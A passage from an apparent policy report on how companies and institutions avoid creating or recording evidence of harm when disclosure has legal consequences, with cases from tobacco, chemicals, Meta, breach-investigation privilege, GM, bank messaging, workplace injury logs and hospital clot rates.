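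Philip Morris moved the work abroad. In 1971 it bought a laboratory in Cologne, which Wakeham had recommended as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth?* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) traces how the company kept the laboratory's reports away from its American offices. The laboratory found that the smoke drifting from a cigarette's burning tip was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, and Philip Morris did not publish the result. The company did study its product, but it wanted the results kept where an American court could not easily reach them.

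Lawyers influenced much of this. Two British industry researchers who visited the American tobacco companies in 1964 reported that a committee of senior lawyers controlled policy on smoking and health, and that its policy was in effect "don't take any chances". *Lawyer Control of Internal Scientific Research to Protect Against Products Liability Lawsuits* (Hanauer et al., 1995) used leaked Brown & Williamson papers to show that lawyers had reviewed research plans and had scientific reports sent through them so that the company could claim legal privilege. Victor DeNoble, whose rats at Philip Morris had learned to press a lever for nicotine, told Congress in 1994 that the company had shut his laboratory in 1984 because it feared how the data would affect lawsuits.

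The companies denied any conspiracy and pointed to the hundreds of millions of dollars they had spent on outside research. They could also argue that a single firm had little reason to duplicate jointly funded research, and that animals were poor subjects because researchers had trouble giving them lung cancer with inhaled smoke. Neither argument explains why Philip Morris paid for animal studies in Germany that it was unwilling to do in Virginia. Kessler rejected the companies' account after a nine-month trial, and an appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

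### Toxic chemicals

No comparable set of documents covers the chemical industry as a whole. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), law professor Wendy Wagner based her argument on manufacturers' incentives. Someone who sues over a cancer has to prove that the chemical can cause that kind of cancer and that it caused theirs. The manufacturer is usually the only party with the money and access to do the research, and the disease may take decades to appear. If the manufacturer runs no tests, the victim probably can't prove that the chemical can cause the cancer, and the case fails. Tests that find a hazard give the victim evidence that the manufacturer paid for.

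American courts recognise a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. But a plaintiff who relies on the duty to test still has to show what the missing test would have found, and so faces much the same lack of evidence as before.

The main federal statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, did little to change companies' incentives because it combined a strict disclosure duty with a very weak collection duty. A company must promptly tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information suggesting a substantial risk. A company that wants to sell a new chemical must submit the safety data it has, but the Act set no minimum amount. The EPA could order tests of a chemical already on the market only after a slow rule-making process in which it had to show,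 among other things, that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were heavily exposed to it.

In 1998 the EPA looked for public results on six basic kinds of test for nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found none for 43 per cent of the chemicals and a full set for only 7 per cent. A full set of tests cost around $200,000 per chemical, a small sum for a product sold in such volumes. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that about 85 per cent of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained no health data.

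These figures fit Wagner's argument, but they would look much the same if companies had seen no reason to pay for tests that neither customers nor regulators demanded. They also overstate how little companies knew, because the EPA counted only public data, and companies submitted thousands of previously unreported studies under an amnesty in the 1990s. After 1998, manufacturers agreed to fill the gaps for more than 2,200 chemicals when the agency asked them to do so voluntarily, which is some evidence against the idea that they strongly wanted to stay ignorant. But they agreed under the threat of compulsory testing, and their competitors were doing the same, so no single firm stood out for having bad results.

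The European Union went further in 2007 with its REACH regulation. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year generally has to register it with safety data, and cannot keep selling it there without that data.

### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, once studied harm to its users extensively. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes focus groups, diary studies and a survey of more than 50,000 people in ten countries. According to a 2019 presentation on the company's internal message board, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published findings like these from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had given it. The leak made it riskier for Meta to have such research on record but no harder to do the research, so what the company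 did next can help show whether the risk of disclosure affected its willingness to study its products.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, emailed his top managers the following day. According to Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of an article from The Verge, he wrote that recent events had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. He said Apple did not seem to study any of this, which had "worked surprisingly well for them". Meta, he wrote, reported more child abuse material than its rivals and was criticized more, because the reports made it look as if its platforms had more of it. He guessed that YouTube was deliberately ignoring the problem, while Twitter and Snap might just lack the resources to study it.

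Zuckerberg's email states the incentive to under-record more plainly than most documents do, and he had the most power to act on it. His proposal is less clear. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* treats the email as a call for less research, and *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that he asked his managers whether to stop research on mental health harms. In the passages that The Verge quoted, he also wrote that Meta deserved credit for studying these problems. Two executives wanted to continue the research, one of them with a narrower range of topics. A third listed options from putting sensitive research under central control to disbanding the teams and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives chose central control.

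Researchers who worked under Meta's new arrangements describe them as much more restrictive than they sound. In September 2025, six current and former employees went public with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, and two of them testified to the US Senate. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) says that researchers on sensitive subjects had to submit plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer for approval at every stage. It says that after Sattizahn's surveys of virtual-reality users found widespread harassment, Meta removed the questions about emotional harm because the answers were too "risky" for it to know. It also says that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could deny knowing about them.

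Cayce Savage led research on young people's safety in virtual reality at Meta, which bought its headset business in 2014 but did not hire anyone to study children's safety in it until she took the job in 2022 (Savage, 2025, *Statement of Cayce Savage*). She told senators that she could not say what percentage of children came to harm because the company had not let her find out. She also described a legal motive, saying that if Meta acknowledged it had users under 13, it would have to remove them to comply with the federal children's privacy law, and its user numbers would fall. In later written answers, Jason Sattizahn said a research director had told him much the same about collecting better data on age (Sattizahn, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*). If these accounts are right, age is the clearest example at Meta of a legal duty that applies only once a company knows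 something, and so discourages it from finding out.

Meta disputes nearly all of this. Its spokespeople, whom Sattizahn quotes in order to rebut them, said the disclosure used selected documents to create a false narrative. They said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, that it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that lawyers did not approve projects or edit results. They also said Meta deleted some material because privacy laws require companies to erase data collected from young children without a parent's consent.

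The 180 approved studies show that Meta did not halt research altogether, and the whistleblowers don't allege that it did. Sattizahn says they did many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they describe. The count doesn't show whether lawyers removed questions or turned down proposals. Checking that would take a list of what they rejected. Privacy law could explain some deletions, although Sattizahn says the interview at issue was with a mother who had consented, and that his team had collected nothing that identified her child. Privacy law does not explain why Meta would drop a survey question about how harassment made people feel.

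Documents from the period support part of the whistleblowers' account. In an October 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, D.C. Superior Court Judge Yvonne Williams examined four sets of messages, written between November 2022 and July 2023, in which Meta researchers passed on what lawyers had told them. In two sets, the lawyers had advised removing findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold the messages as privileged because she found probable cause to believe it had sought the advice to obscure its liability.

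Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams noted that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice. Meta told reporters that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, in which business groups side with Meta, argues that the ruling could turn ordinary legal advice into evidence of misconduct. The groups have a point, since lawyers are supposed to warn clients about careless wording, but advice to block a study goes beyond wording. In July 2026 the District's appeals court declined to intervene because the ruling was not a clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), so it did not go as far as endorsing the ruling.

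The fourth set of messages concerned a presentation for executives, and seems to be the exchange that came up at a trial in Oakland in August 2026. In July 2023, a director of product design at Instagram complained that lawyers had cut figures on teenagers' exposure to content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. The lawyers worried that the executives might later have to testify about the figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026). "At this point I feel we are purposefully omitting stats," the director wrote. In this case Meta had done the research, and the lawyers were trying to keep its executives from learning the results.

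Evidence of harm can also be lost through the way a company classifies content. Meta reported the "prevalence" of content that broke its rules. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified at the same trial that when his team asked about harm directly, it found 100 to 400 times as much as the prevalence figures covered. The measure had a legitimate use, because a company needs to know how often people break its rules, but it did not count distressing material that the rules allowed.

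Two earlier episodes are harder to interpret. In 2018, Meta staff proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, but the company never carried it out, according to Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show* (2026). The recorded worry was that one outside expert might suggest changes that product teams would refuse to make. Meta says it did other research on the subject. In 2020, Meta ran an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers for American school districts allege that Meta then called off further work, according to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025). Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. This is a serious objection, since participants know they have quit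 and may report feeling better because they expect to. But Meta could have run a better experiment if it wanted the answer, and some of its staff had told a senior executive that the findings were valid.

A senior data analyst at Meta has also given a less sinister reason for secrecy. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that he told a Tennessee jury the 2021 leak had convinced him the company should keep its research internal, because outsiders would misinterpret it. This is a reason not to publish research, but not a reason to avoid doing it unless the company expects leaks, as Meta's executives did by then.

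Juries have since ruled against Meta twice over harm to young users. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation and effects on mental health, and set a penalty of $375 million, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). A day later a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child, holding Meta responsible for 70 per cent and Google for the rest, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta said it would contest both verdicts, and appealed the second in July. In August it agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), which adds that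 thousands of other suits are pending. The Los Angeles Times reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

None of these outcomes decided whether Meta had cut back its research, but they suggest that Zuckerberg had judged the incentive correctly. The states built their case largely on Meta's own studies and messages, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Most of the internal documents at the Los Angeles trial were also Meta's. The jury may have blamed Meta more than YouTube because Instagram did more harm, or because Meta had left more evidence. The settlements partly address the problem by letting outsiders create evidence. Meta is to share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. An independent auditor will also have access, but only to company records that are not privileged, according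 to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). If lawyers keep supervising research, privilege may make it hard for the auditor to see the most important parts of it.

### Lead and radon in homes

Homeowners face a disclosure duty much like those in the new AI laws. A 1992 federal law requires anyone selling or renting out a home built before 1978 to tell the buyer or tenant about any lead paint they know of and hand over any reports they have on it, but doesn't require them to test for it. Many states have similar rules for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and causes lung cancer, and their disclosure forms generally cover only what the seller knows.

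A radon kit costs a few tens of dollars, so cost is a poor excuse for not testing. An owner who finds a high level can pay for ventilation or disclose the result and probably accept less for the house, whereas an owner who hasn't tested can truthfully tick "unknown". Landlords have more to lose from a bad lead report, because they must show it to every new tenant. As in the example of the house with water under its foundations, owners who expect to find no problem have the most reason to test. Landlords, for example, are exempt from the federal rule if a certified inspector has found the home free of lead paint.

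Sellers gain less from ignorance when buyers can test a home themselves. Under the federal rule, buyers have ten days to arrange a lead inspection before the contract binds them, and they can make an offer conditional on a radon test. If a buyer withdraws after testing, a seller who has read the results must disclose them to the next buyer, which gives sellers a reason not to ask for a copy.

There is little direct evidence on whether owners test less because of these rules. A low rate of testing would not prove that they do, because many people have never thought about radon. A convincing study would compare how often owners tested homes built just before and just after the 1978 cut-off, both before and after the lead rule took effect in 1996. It would exclude tests that buyers ordered.

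### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence is strongest for tobacco, where it includes written policy, closed laboratories, research moved abroad, and a judge's findings after a full trial. The evidence about Meta is the next strongest. Its researchers recorded instructions from lawyers to block or change studies, and former employees have described many more to the Senate. However, Meta denies their account, no court has ruled on whether it followed the lawyers' advice, and it continued to do research throughout. For chemicals, the shortage of tests is well measured, but the motive is inferred. For lead and radon, the case for avoidance rests on incentives alone.

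No one has measured how much the greater consequences of disclosure reduced testing in any of the four cases. The two cases with documented instructions arose mainly from fear of lawsuits and leaks, which can expose any document a company holds. The chemical and housing rules are closer to California's and New York's AI laws because they require people to report what they know but don't make them find out much. The evidence of deliberate avoidance is weakest for those two rules.

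## Do organisations write less down when an investigation could be used in court?

Meta's lawyers tried to influence which studies the company did. Lawyers also influence how companies investigate incidents, and the best evidence comes from data breaches. After a breach, the company usually hires a forensic firm to work out how the intruders got in. Anyone who later sues the company will want the firm's report, but many of the American lawyers who run these investigations say they tell the technicians not to write one.

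A company can also keep a damaging finding out of its records by wording it so mildly that readers miss the point, or by discussing it on a channel it does not record. Lawyers have softened the wording of breach reports, and General Motors trained employees on which words to avoid. Bankers' use of private messaging apps is the best-documented example of unrecorded discussion.

### Legal privilege and the Capital One report

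In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but legal privilege lets a party withhold some of them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with an expert the lawyer hired to help. A related rule, work-product protection, covers material a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a company may have to hand over its server logs but be able to withhold an expert's explanation of them.

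Companies often put a law firm in charge of the investigation to gain this protection. But a company has to find and fix the security flaw in its network whether or not anyone sues, so courts must decide whether a report served a legal purpose or an ordinary business one.

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One discovered that an intruder had taken personal data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The next day it hired a law firm, which engaged the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020), Mandiant's report went to the bank's board, its regulators, its auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department.

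In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing the bank, and a district judge upheld the order on June 25. To withhold the report, Capital One had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same one without the prospect of a lawsuit, and it could not. The bank objected that the order would push companies to hire investigators who did not know their systems. The judge replied in a footnote that companies could use different vendors, contracts or teams for legal work.

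The court did protect another report in the same case, by the accounting firm PwC. According to Akin Gump's *Protecting Privilege*, Capital One had hired PwC to advise its legal department after customers filed more than 60 lawsuits. A company could therefore still protect a report written only for its lawyers, but avoiding a report was cheaper and safer. Sullivan & Cromwell suggested that after a breach companies should consider "determining whether a report is necessary", and Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* advises them to give substantive updates by phone where possible, because emails are easy to forward.

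### Reports that nobody writes

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is the main study of how such advice affects investigations. It draws on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, held from 2020 to 2022. Its companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 forensic investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators. They came from 70 per cent of the law firms and 65 per cent of the forensic firms that work with more than two cyber insurers. Insurers matter because they often pay for the investigation and direct the company to a law firm.

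The researchers questioned 23 of the lawyers in detail about confidentiality. None of the 23 always encouraged a written report, and about half routinely told forensic firms not to write one. One lawyer estimated that 75 per cent of his cases had produced a report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75 per cent now did not. A forensic investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups". These percentages are estimates from memory. Small law firms that handle many breaches for insurers were the most likely to avoid reports, while lawyers at large firms more often decided case by case.

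Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they would be unlikely to ask for a written report on a breach if the client's security had been very poor or if a lawsuit was likely. A report was more likely when the breach had got past good defences. Anyone who studied only the written reports would therefore overestimate how careful companies are.

Recommendations are especially likely to go unwritten. One lawyer said that when forensic firms offered nine ideas for improving security, he told them to leave the ideas out of the report. He feared that the client would adopt only three and then suffer another breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Forensic investigators were also wary of proposing tests that the lawyers had not requested, because the same lawyers would decide who got the next job.

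In 2014, General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He reported to its board in May 2014 that a number of employees had taken no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. This does not show that any lawyer had given such an order. Without notes, though, an investigator has to rely on what people remember years later.

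### Findings in softer language

Lawyers who allow a report usually help to write it. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that his guidelines for forensic firms included "no adjectives, no adverbs". Another objected to a preliminary report that accused the client of a "pervasive culture of non-compliance", an opinion that a technician may not be qualified to give. But a former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Readers need that technical finding to understand how the intruder got in.

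GM taught its staff to soften their language. A 2008 training presentation listed 69 words and phrases to avoid, including "deathtrap" and "widow-maker". It also suggested writing "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The American car-safety regulator published the presentation in May 2014, along with a $35 million settlement.

A company has good reason to discourage engineers from writing "deathtrap" in an email about a loose screw. "Defect" is different, because American carmakers must notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. If engineers avoid the word, people are less likely to ask whether that duty applies. The employee who drafted a bulletin to dealers about the ignition switch told Valukas that GM generally kept the "hot" word "stall" out of such bulletins because it might raise a concern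 about safety. Without that word, the bulletin would have been harder to find for a dealer whose customer complained of stalling.

Auditors can detect softened language more easily than a missing report, because they can compare the document's wording with earlier drafts and the underlying data, if they survive.

### What the missing reports cost

Avoiding written reports also harms the breached company. Forensic investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that they could not read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, and that the people they briefed might leave before the company had finished its repairs. IT managers can use a written recommendation to argue for a bigger budget, but not if the forensic firm reports only to the lawyer. Lawyers who relay the technical advice themselves often make mistakes.

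Trying to keep an investigation privileged can also slow it down. Since the Capital One ruling, some lawyers have preferred a forensic firm that has never worked for the client. The new firm has to learn the network while the intruder may still be inside it. One investigator warned that short-lived evidence could disappear while he waited for a lawyer to pass on a request.

Insurers could use forensic reports to learn which defences work and to set prices, but they almost never receive anything in writing. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees a report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. An insurance broker said lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. After heavy losses from ransomware in 2020, one underwriter overhauled the company's pricing model using personal understanding, "not from real data".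 Insurers have partly accepted this because they would also have to pay if the client lost a lawsuit. Some said most insurers would not know how to read a forensic report anyway.

How much a regulator learns depends on its power over the company. One law firm never gave regulators documents and answered their questions only orally. Many lawyers thought it was not worth complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission, but one always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) because his clients had to deal with the agency on other matters. A state insurance regulator could usually get information from insurers that had suffered a breach, because it could threaten their licences. Even a powerful regulator cannot obtain a report that nobody wrote, and one official now rarely asked whether a report existed, though he said he often did not need one to establish a violation.

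### How much the interviews can show

Lawyers have a reasonable defence of some of these practices. Early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case the chief executive blamed the IT director's infected computer, until timestamps showed the break-in had begun earlier. If someone had put the mistaken theory in an email, opposing lawyers could have quoted it years later. Lawyers also complained that forensic firms fill their reports with generic recommendations to sell more services, and many thought an oral briefing or a memo from the lawyer was enough for the client. These arguments don't justify avoiding a report because the findings were, as one lawyer put it, "just so bad".

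The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Nobody has counted how many forensic reports were written before and after June 2020. Data breach lawsuits also became much more common from 2020, which Greenberg Traurig links to a California privacy law allowing damages of $100 to $750 per person. Lawyers might have cut back on reports for that reason even if Capital One had won.

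The interviewees had interests of their own, since forensic firms are paid to write reports and lawyers benefit from controlling investigations. The researchers interviewed no companies' in-house general counsel and did not record how many people declined to be interviewed. Even so, the lawyers' accounts of their own conduct are fairly convincing, because they describe behaviour that a judge or regulator might criticise. Forensic investigators often disagreed with the lawyers about the consequences, but agreed that they now wrote fewer reports.

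The interviews give less support to the idea that fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing their security. Most interviewees thought the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk, even though privilege rarely covers tests done before a breach. A few lawyers worried that some clients were put off, and several lawyers tried to keep damaging results out of final reports. After receiving a "terrible" assessment, one asked the forensic firm to leave it as a draft.

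An AI developer's evaluation of an unreleased model is more like these tests than like a breach investigation, because the developer needs the result and usually nobody is about to sue. The breach evidence applies more directly to investigations of AI incidents. (Claims about lawyers' role in such investigations at OpenAI are disputed, and a later section examines them.)

### Court rulings since Capital One

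Several courts have followed the Capital One ruling. In 2021, judges ordered the law firm Clark Hill and the convenience-store chain Rutter's to hand over forensic reports. In December 2023, a judge in Washington state went further in a case against the restaurant and hotel company McMenamins by refusing to protect emails between the company and its lawyers about the facts of the attack if the forensic firm was copied in, according to Greenberg Traurig. The law firm Baker Donelson cites a 2025 Australian ruling involving the health insurer Medibank as a similar loss of privilege.

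Other companies have kept their reports private. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response*, describe a 2021 ruling in favour of the hotel chain Marriott. IBM had worked for Marriott for years before the breach, as Mandiant had for Capital One, but Marriott and its law firm signed a new agreement with IBM for the investigation. A lawyer advising a client on the first day of a breach therefore cannot be sure whether a report will stay private.

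The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave companies firmer protection against disclosing internal investigations in *In re FirstEnergy Corp* (2025). FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had hired two law firms to investigate its alleged part in a bribery scheme, and its shareholders wanted the results. In October 2025, the court ruled that both investigations were privileged because the company had sought legal advice, even if it later used that advice for business decisions. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the court was concerned that the lower court's order would discourage "full and frank communication" with lawyers. Mealey's *6th Circuit Won't Rehear Decision Vacating Deposition Order Against FirstEnergy* (2025) reports that the court declined to rehear the case that November.

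FirstEnergy's case did not involve a data breach, and the decision binds federal courts in only four states. In The Legal Intelligencer's *How ‘FirstEnergy’ Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026), lawyers who defend companies argue that its reasoning can also protect forensic reports on breaches. They expect opponents to reply that security staff usually detect a breach and start investigating it as routine business before anyone calls a lawyer. If the decision makes lawyers more confident, they may allow more written reports. These would help the companies' own engineers, but regulators and victims still might not see them unless legislators also changed the rules on privilege, as a later section discusses.

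### Conversations outside the recorded channel

Breached companies generally have no duty to commission a forensic report. By contrast, an SEC rule requires American securities brokers to keep written messages about their business for at least three years. Firms archive their own email and chat systems to comply, but the archives miss texts and WhatsApp messages sent from employees' personal phones.

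In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep such messages, and JPMorgan companies paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. Managers responsible for enforcing the rule had broken it themselves. The SEC said the missing messages had hampered its other investigations, because the firm had not searched personal devices when it answered requests for documents. In September 2022 the two agencies announced penalties of more than $1.8 billion against large Wall Street firms. By January 2025 penalties since the JPMorgan case totalled more than $3 billion, including over $2 billion from the SEC.

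The size of the penalties does not show that the bankers were hiding misconduct. They may have texted because clients like to, or because many of them were working from home during the pandemic. Some individual cases offer better evidence of intent. For example, the CFTC found that the head of a trading desk at Bank of America had told traders to delete messages from their personal phones and to use Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically.

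Employees who message each other on personal phones often leave more evidence than those who write nothing down, because the sender and the recipient may both still have the message. SEC staff therefore had firms collect messages from the personal devices of a sample of employees. This method fails if everyone in the conversation has deleted the messages, or if they spoke in a call instead.

Enforcement has since eased. In September 2024 the SEC imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own violations. At the time, two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, called for a different approach, arguing that even firms that tried hard to comply could not capture every message. Uyeda became acting chairman in January 2025, a week after the SEC announced its last large round of settlements, and the campaign largely ended. The fall in penalties reflects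 a change in the regulator's priorities, so it does not show whether bankers have stopped using private apps for business.

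## Do recorded incidents fall when the count has consequences?

Interviews and court documents can show that people avoided making records, but they rarely show how many records are missing. Better estimates are available in fields where regulators collect counts. Researchers can check, for example, whether factories log fewer injuries once inspectors use the logs to choose which factories to inspect, or whether pollution monitors stop working on days when pollution is high.

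A recorded count depends on how many events happened and on the capture rate, which is the share of those events that get recorded. Suppose two hospitals each have 15 blood clots per 1,000 operations. One scans widely and finds 12 of them, while the other scans little and finds five. The second hospital will look more than twice as safe to anyone who compares the recorded clots. If the first hospital then scans less and finds only nine, its recorded rate falls by a quarter although its patients are no better off. Researchers can distinguish a fall in harm from a fall in the capture rate only if they have a measure of harm that the organisation doesn't control, or can compare places where the count has consequences with places where it doesn't.

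### Workplace injuries

Except in some low-risk industries, American employers with more than ten workers must log every work injury that needs more than first aid. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, uses injury rates to decide which sites to inspect. High rates can also raise an employer's insurance premiums and prevent a construction firm from winning a contract.

In late 1981, inspectors from the federal government and several states began reading a plant's injury log before deciding whether to inspect the plant. Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, compared reported injury rates before and after the change, in states and industries that used the new procedure and in those that did not. They studied 3,059 plants that had not had an inspection. Depending on the statistical model, reported rates fell by 5 to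 14 per cent in plants that might face a records check, other things being equal. A nationwide fall in injuries cannot explain this, because the comparison plants would have shared it. But managers who want a clean log can either leave injuries out or prevent them, and the logs alone do not show which they did.

Audits of the logs give mixed results. *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, cited two studies in which about 23 per cent of the work sites visited had under-recorded injuries and illnesses. In another study, about half of 40 chemical employers had incomplete logs. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) reported that OSHA's audits of logs from 2003 to 2005, which covered about 250 sites a year, found the logs more than 90 per cent accurate.

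However, almost everything OSHA's inspectors checked came from the employer, including medical records, accident reports and insurance claims. Inspectors could use these to find an injury that was missing from the log but recorded elsewhere, but not one that a worker had never mentioned. They could have learned of unreported injuries by interviewing workers, but they held interviews in only about half of the audits, and usually with fewer people than the procedures recommended. The audits also took place about two years after the injuries, when many workers had left or forgotten. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows that the logs agreed with the employers' other files, but is weak evidence that the logs were complete.

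GAO also surveyed a random sample of the doctors, physician assistants and nurses who treat injured workers. Of those who replied, 53 per cent had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries, and 47 per cent had felt it from workers. More than a third said officials or workers had asked them to give inadequate treatment to keep an injury off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one certified that first aid was enough. Forty-four per cent thought the pressure had at least a minor effect on the accuracy of records, but only 15 per cent thought the effect was major.

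Some of the workers' reluctance may come from schemes that award prizes for low injury counts. Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers, 61 per cent knew of such schemes at the sites they served, compared with 41 per cent of those who had felt none. This is only suggestive, because practitioners who know their sites well may notice both the pressure and the schemes. GAO returned to the subject in 2012 and warned that OSHA could be recognising employers as exemplary without realising that their incentive schemes discouraged reporting, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

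Many errors have more ordinary causes. In GAO's 2009 survey, 41 per cent of practitioners said that company officials' misreading of the rules affected the records. Some record-keepers, for instance, wrongly believed that an injury belonged on the log only if the worker could claim compensation for it. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* cites research in Washington state in which 90 per cent of employers failed to record injuries correctly in a federal survey. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) found that employers had submitted no data for more than half of the workplaces that met the reporting criteria. Failures this common are probably due in large part to ignorance of the rules and lack of staff, though an employer might also skip the filing on purpose after a bad year.

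Employers with a good safety climate can look worse than those with a poor one because they record more of their injuries. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites a finding by Probst and colleagues that 81 per cent of eligible injuries went unreported in organisations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47 per cent in those with a good one. At those rates, if two such organisations each had 100 injuries, the one with the good climate would record 53 and the other 19.

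There is also good evidence that inspections reduce real injuries. A review for the Department of Labor (2014) highlighted a study that measured injuries through workers' compensation records, which depend less on the employer's log. In that study, inspections cut injury rates by 9 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent. California's inspectors had chosen the companies at random, and the benefits lasted at least four years, according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine. ISHN adds that logs tend to become more complete after an inspection, so the recorded count may rise while the number of injuries falls. Compensation records also have gaps, since a worker who fears for his job may not file a claim.

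The log's consequences have since grown. OSHA now publishes details of individual cases from many large employers and uses them to target enforcement, according to National Law Review's *OSHA's 2024 ITA Data* (2025).

### Blood clots after surgery

After surgery, a blood clot can form in a deep vein, travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Many clots cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital finds them only if it scans for them. American hospitals' clot rates are public, and some payment schemes use them.

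Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, tested whether hospitals' clot rates reflect the quality of care or the amount of scanning. According to HealthDay, they combined quality data from 2,838 hospitals with insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients. Hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment to more patients but had higher clot rates, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Clot rates also rose with the amount of scanning. MDedge reports that the hospitals that scanned least diagnosed 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges, while those that scanned most diagnosed 13.5. Researchers call this surveillance bias, meaning that those who look more closely for harm find more of it.

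Sicker patients could account for part of the gap. Large hospitals that take difficult cases may have better quality scores, more scans and more real clots, and insurance claims describe a patient's condition only roughly. After critics questioned the adjustment, Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) re-examined the question with more detailed clinical data in *Association between Hospital Imaging Use and Venous Thromboembolism Events Rates*. A systematic review, *Does Surveillance Bias Influence the Validity of Measures of Inpatient Complications?*, found ten articles on clots, and in nine of them more scanning was associated with more diagnoses. Seven of the ten studied injured patients, who may be scanned for different reasons. By 2015, Chung, Ju and colleagues regarded the bias as established in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure*, although Bilimoria was an author of all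 three papers named here.

These findings show that hospitals could improve their rates by ordering fewer scans, which is easier than preventing clots, but not that any have done so for that reason. A hospital that scans little isn't necessarily careless, because some clots would never have harmed anyone. In an editorial published with the 2013 study, Edwin Livingston worried that hospitals anxious about clots might instead be giving preventive drugs to many patients who were unlikely to benefit.

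### Air pollution monitors

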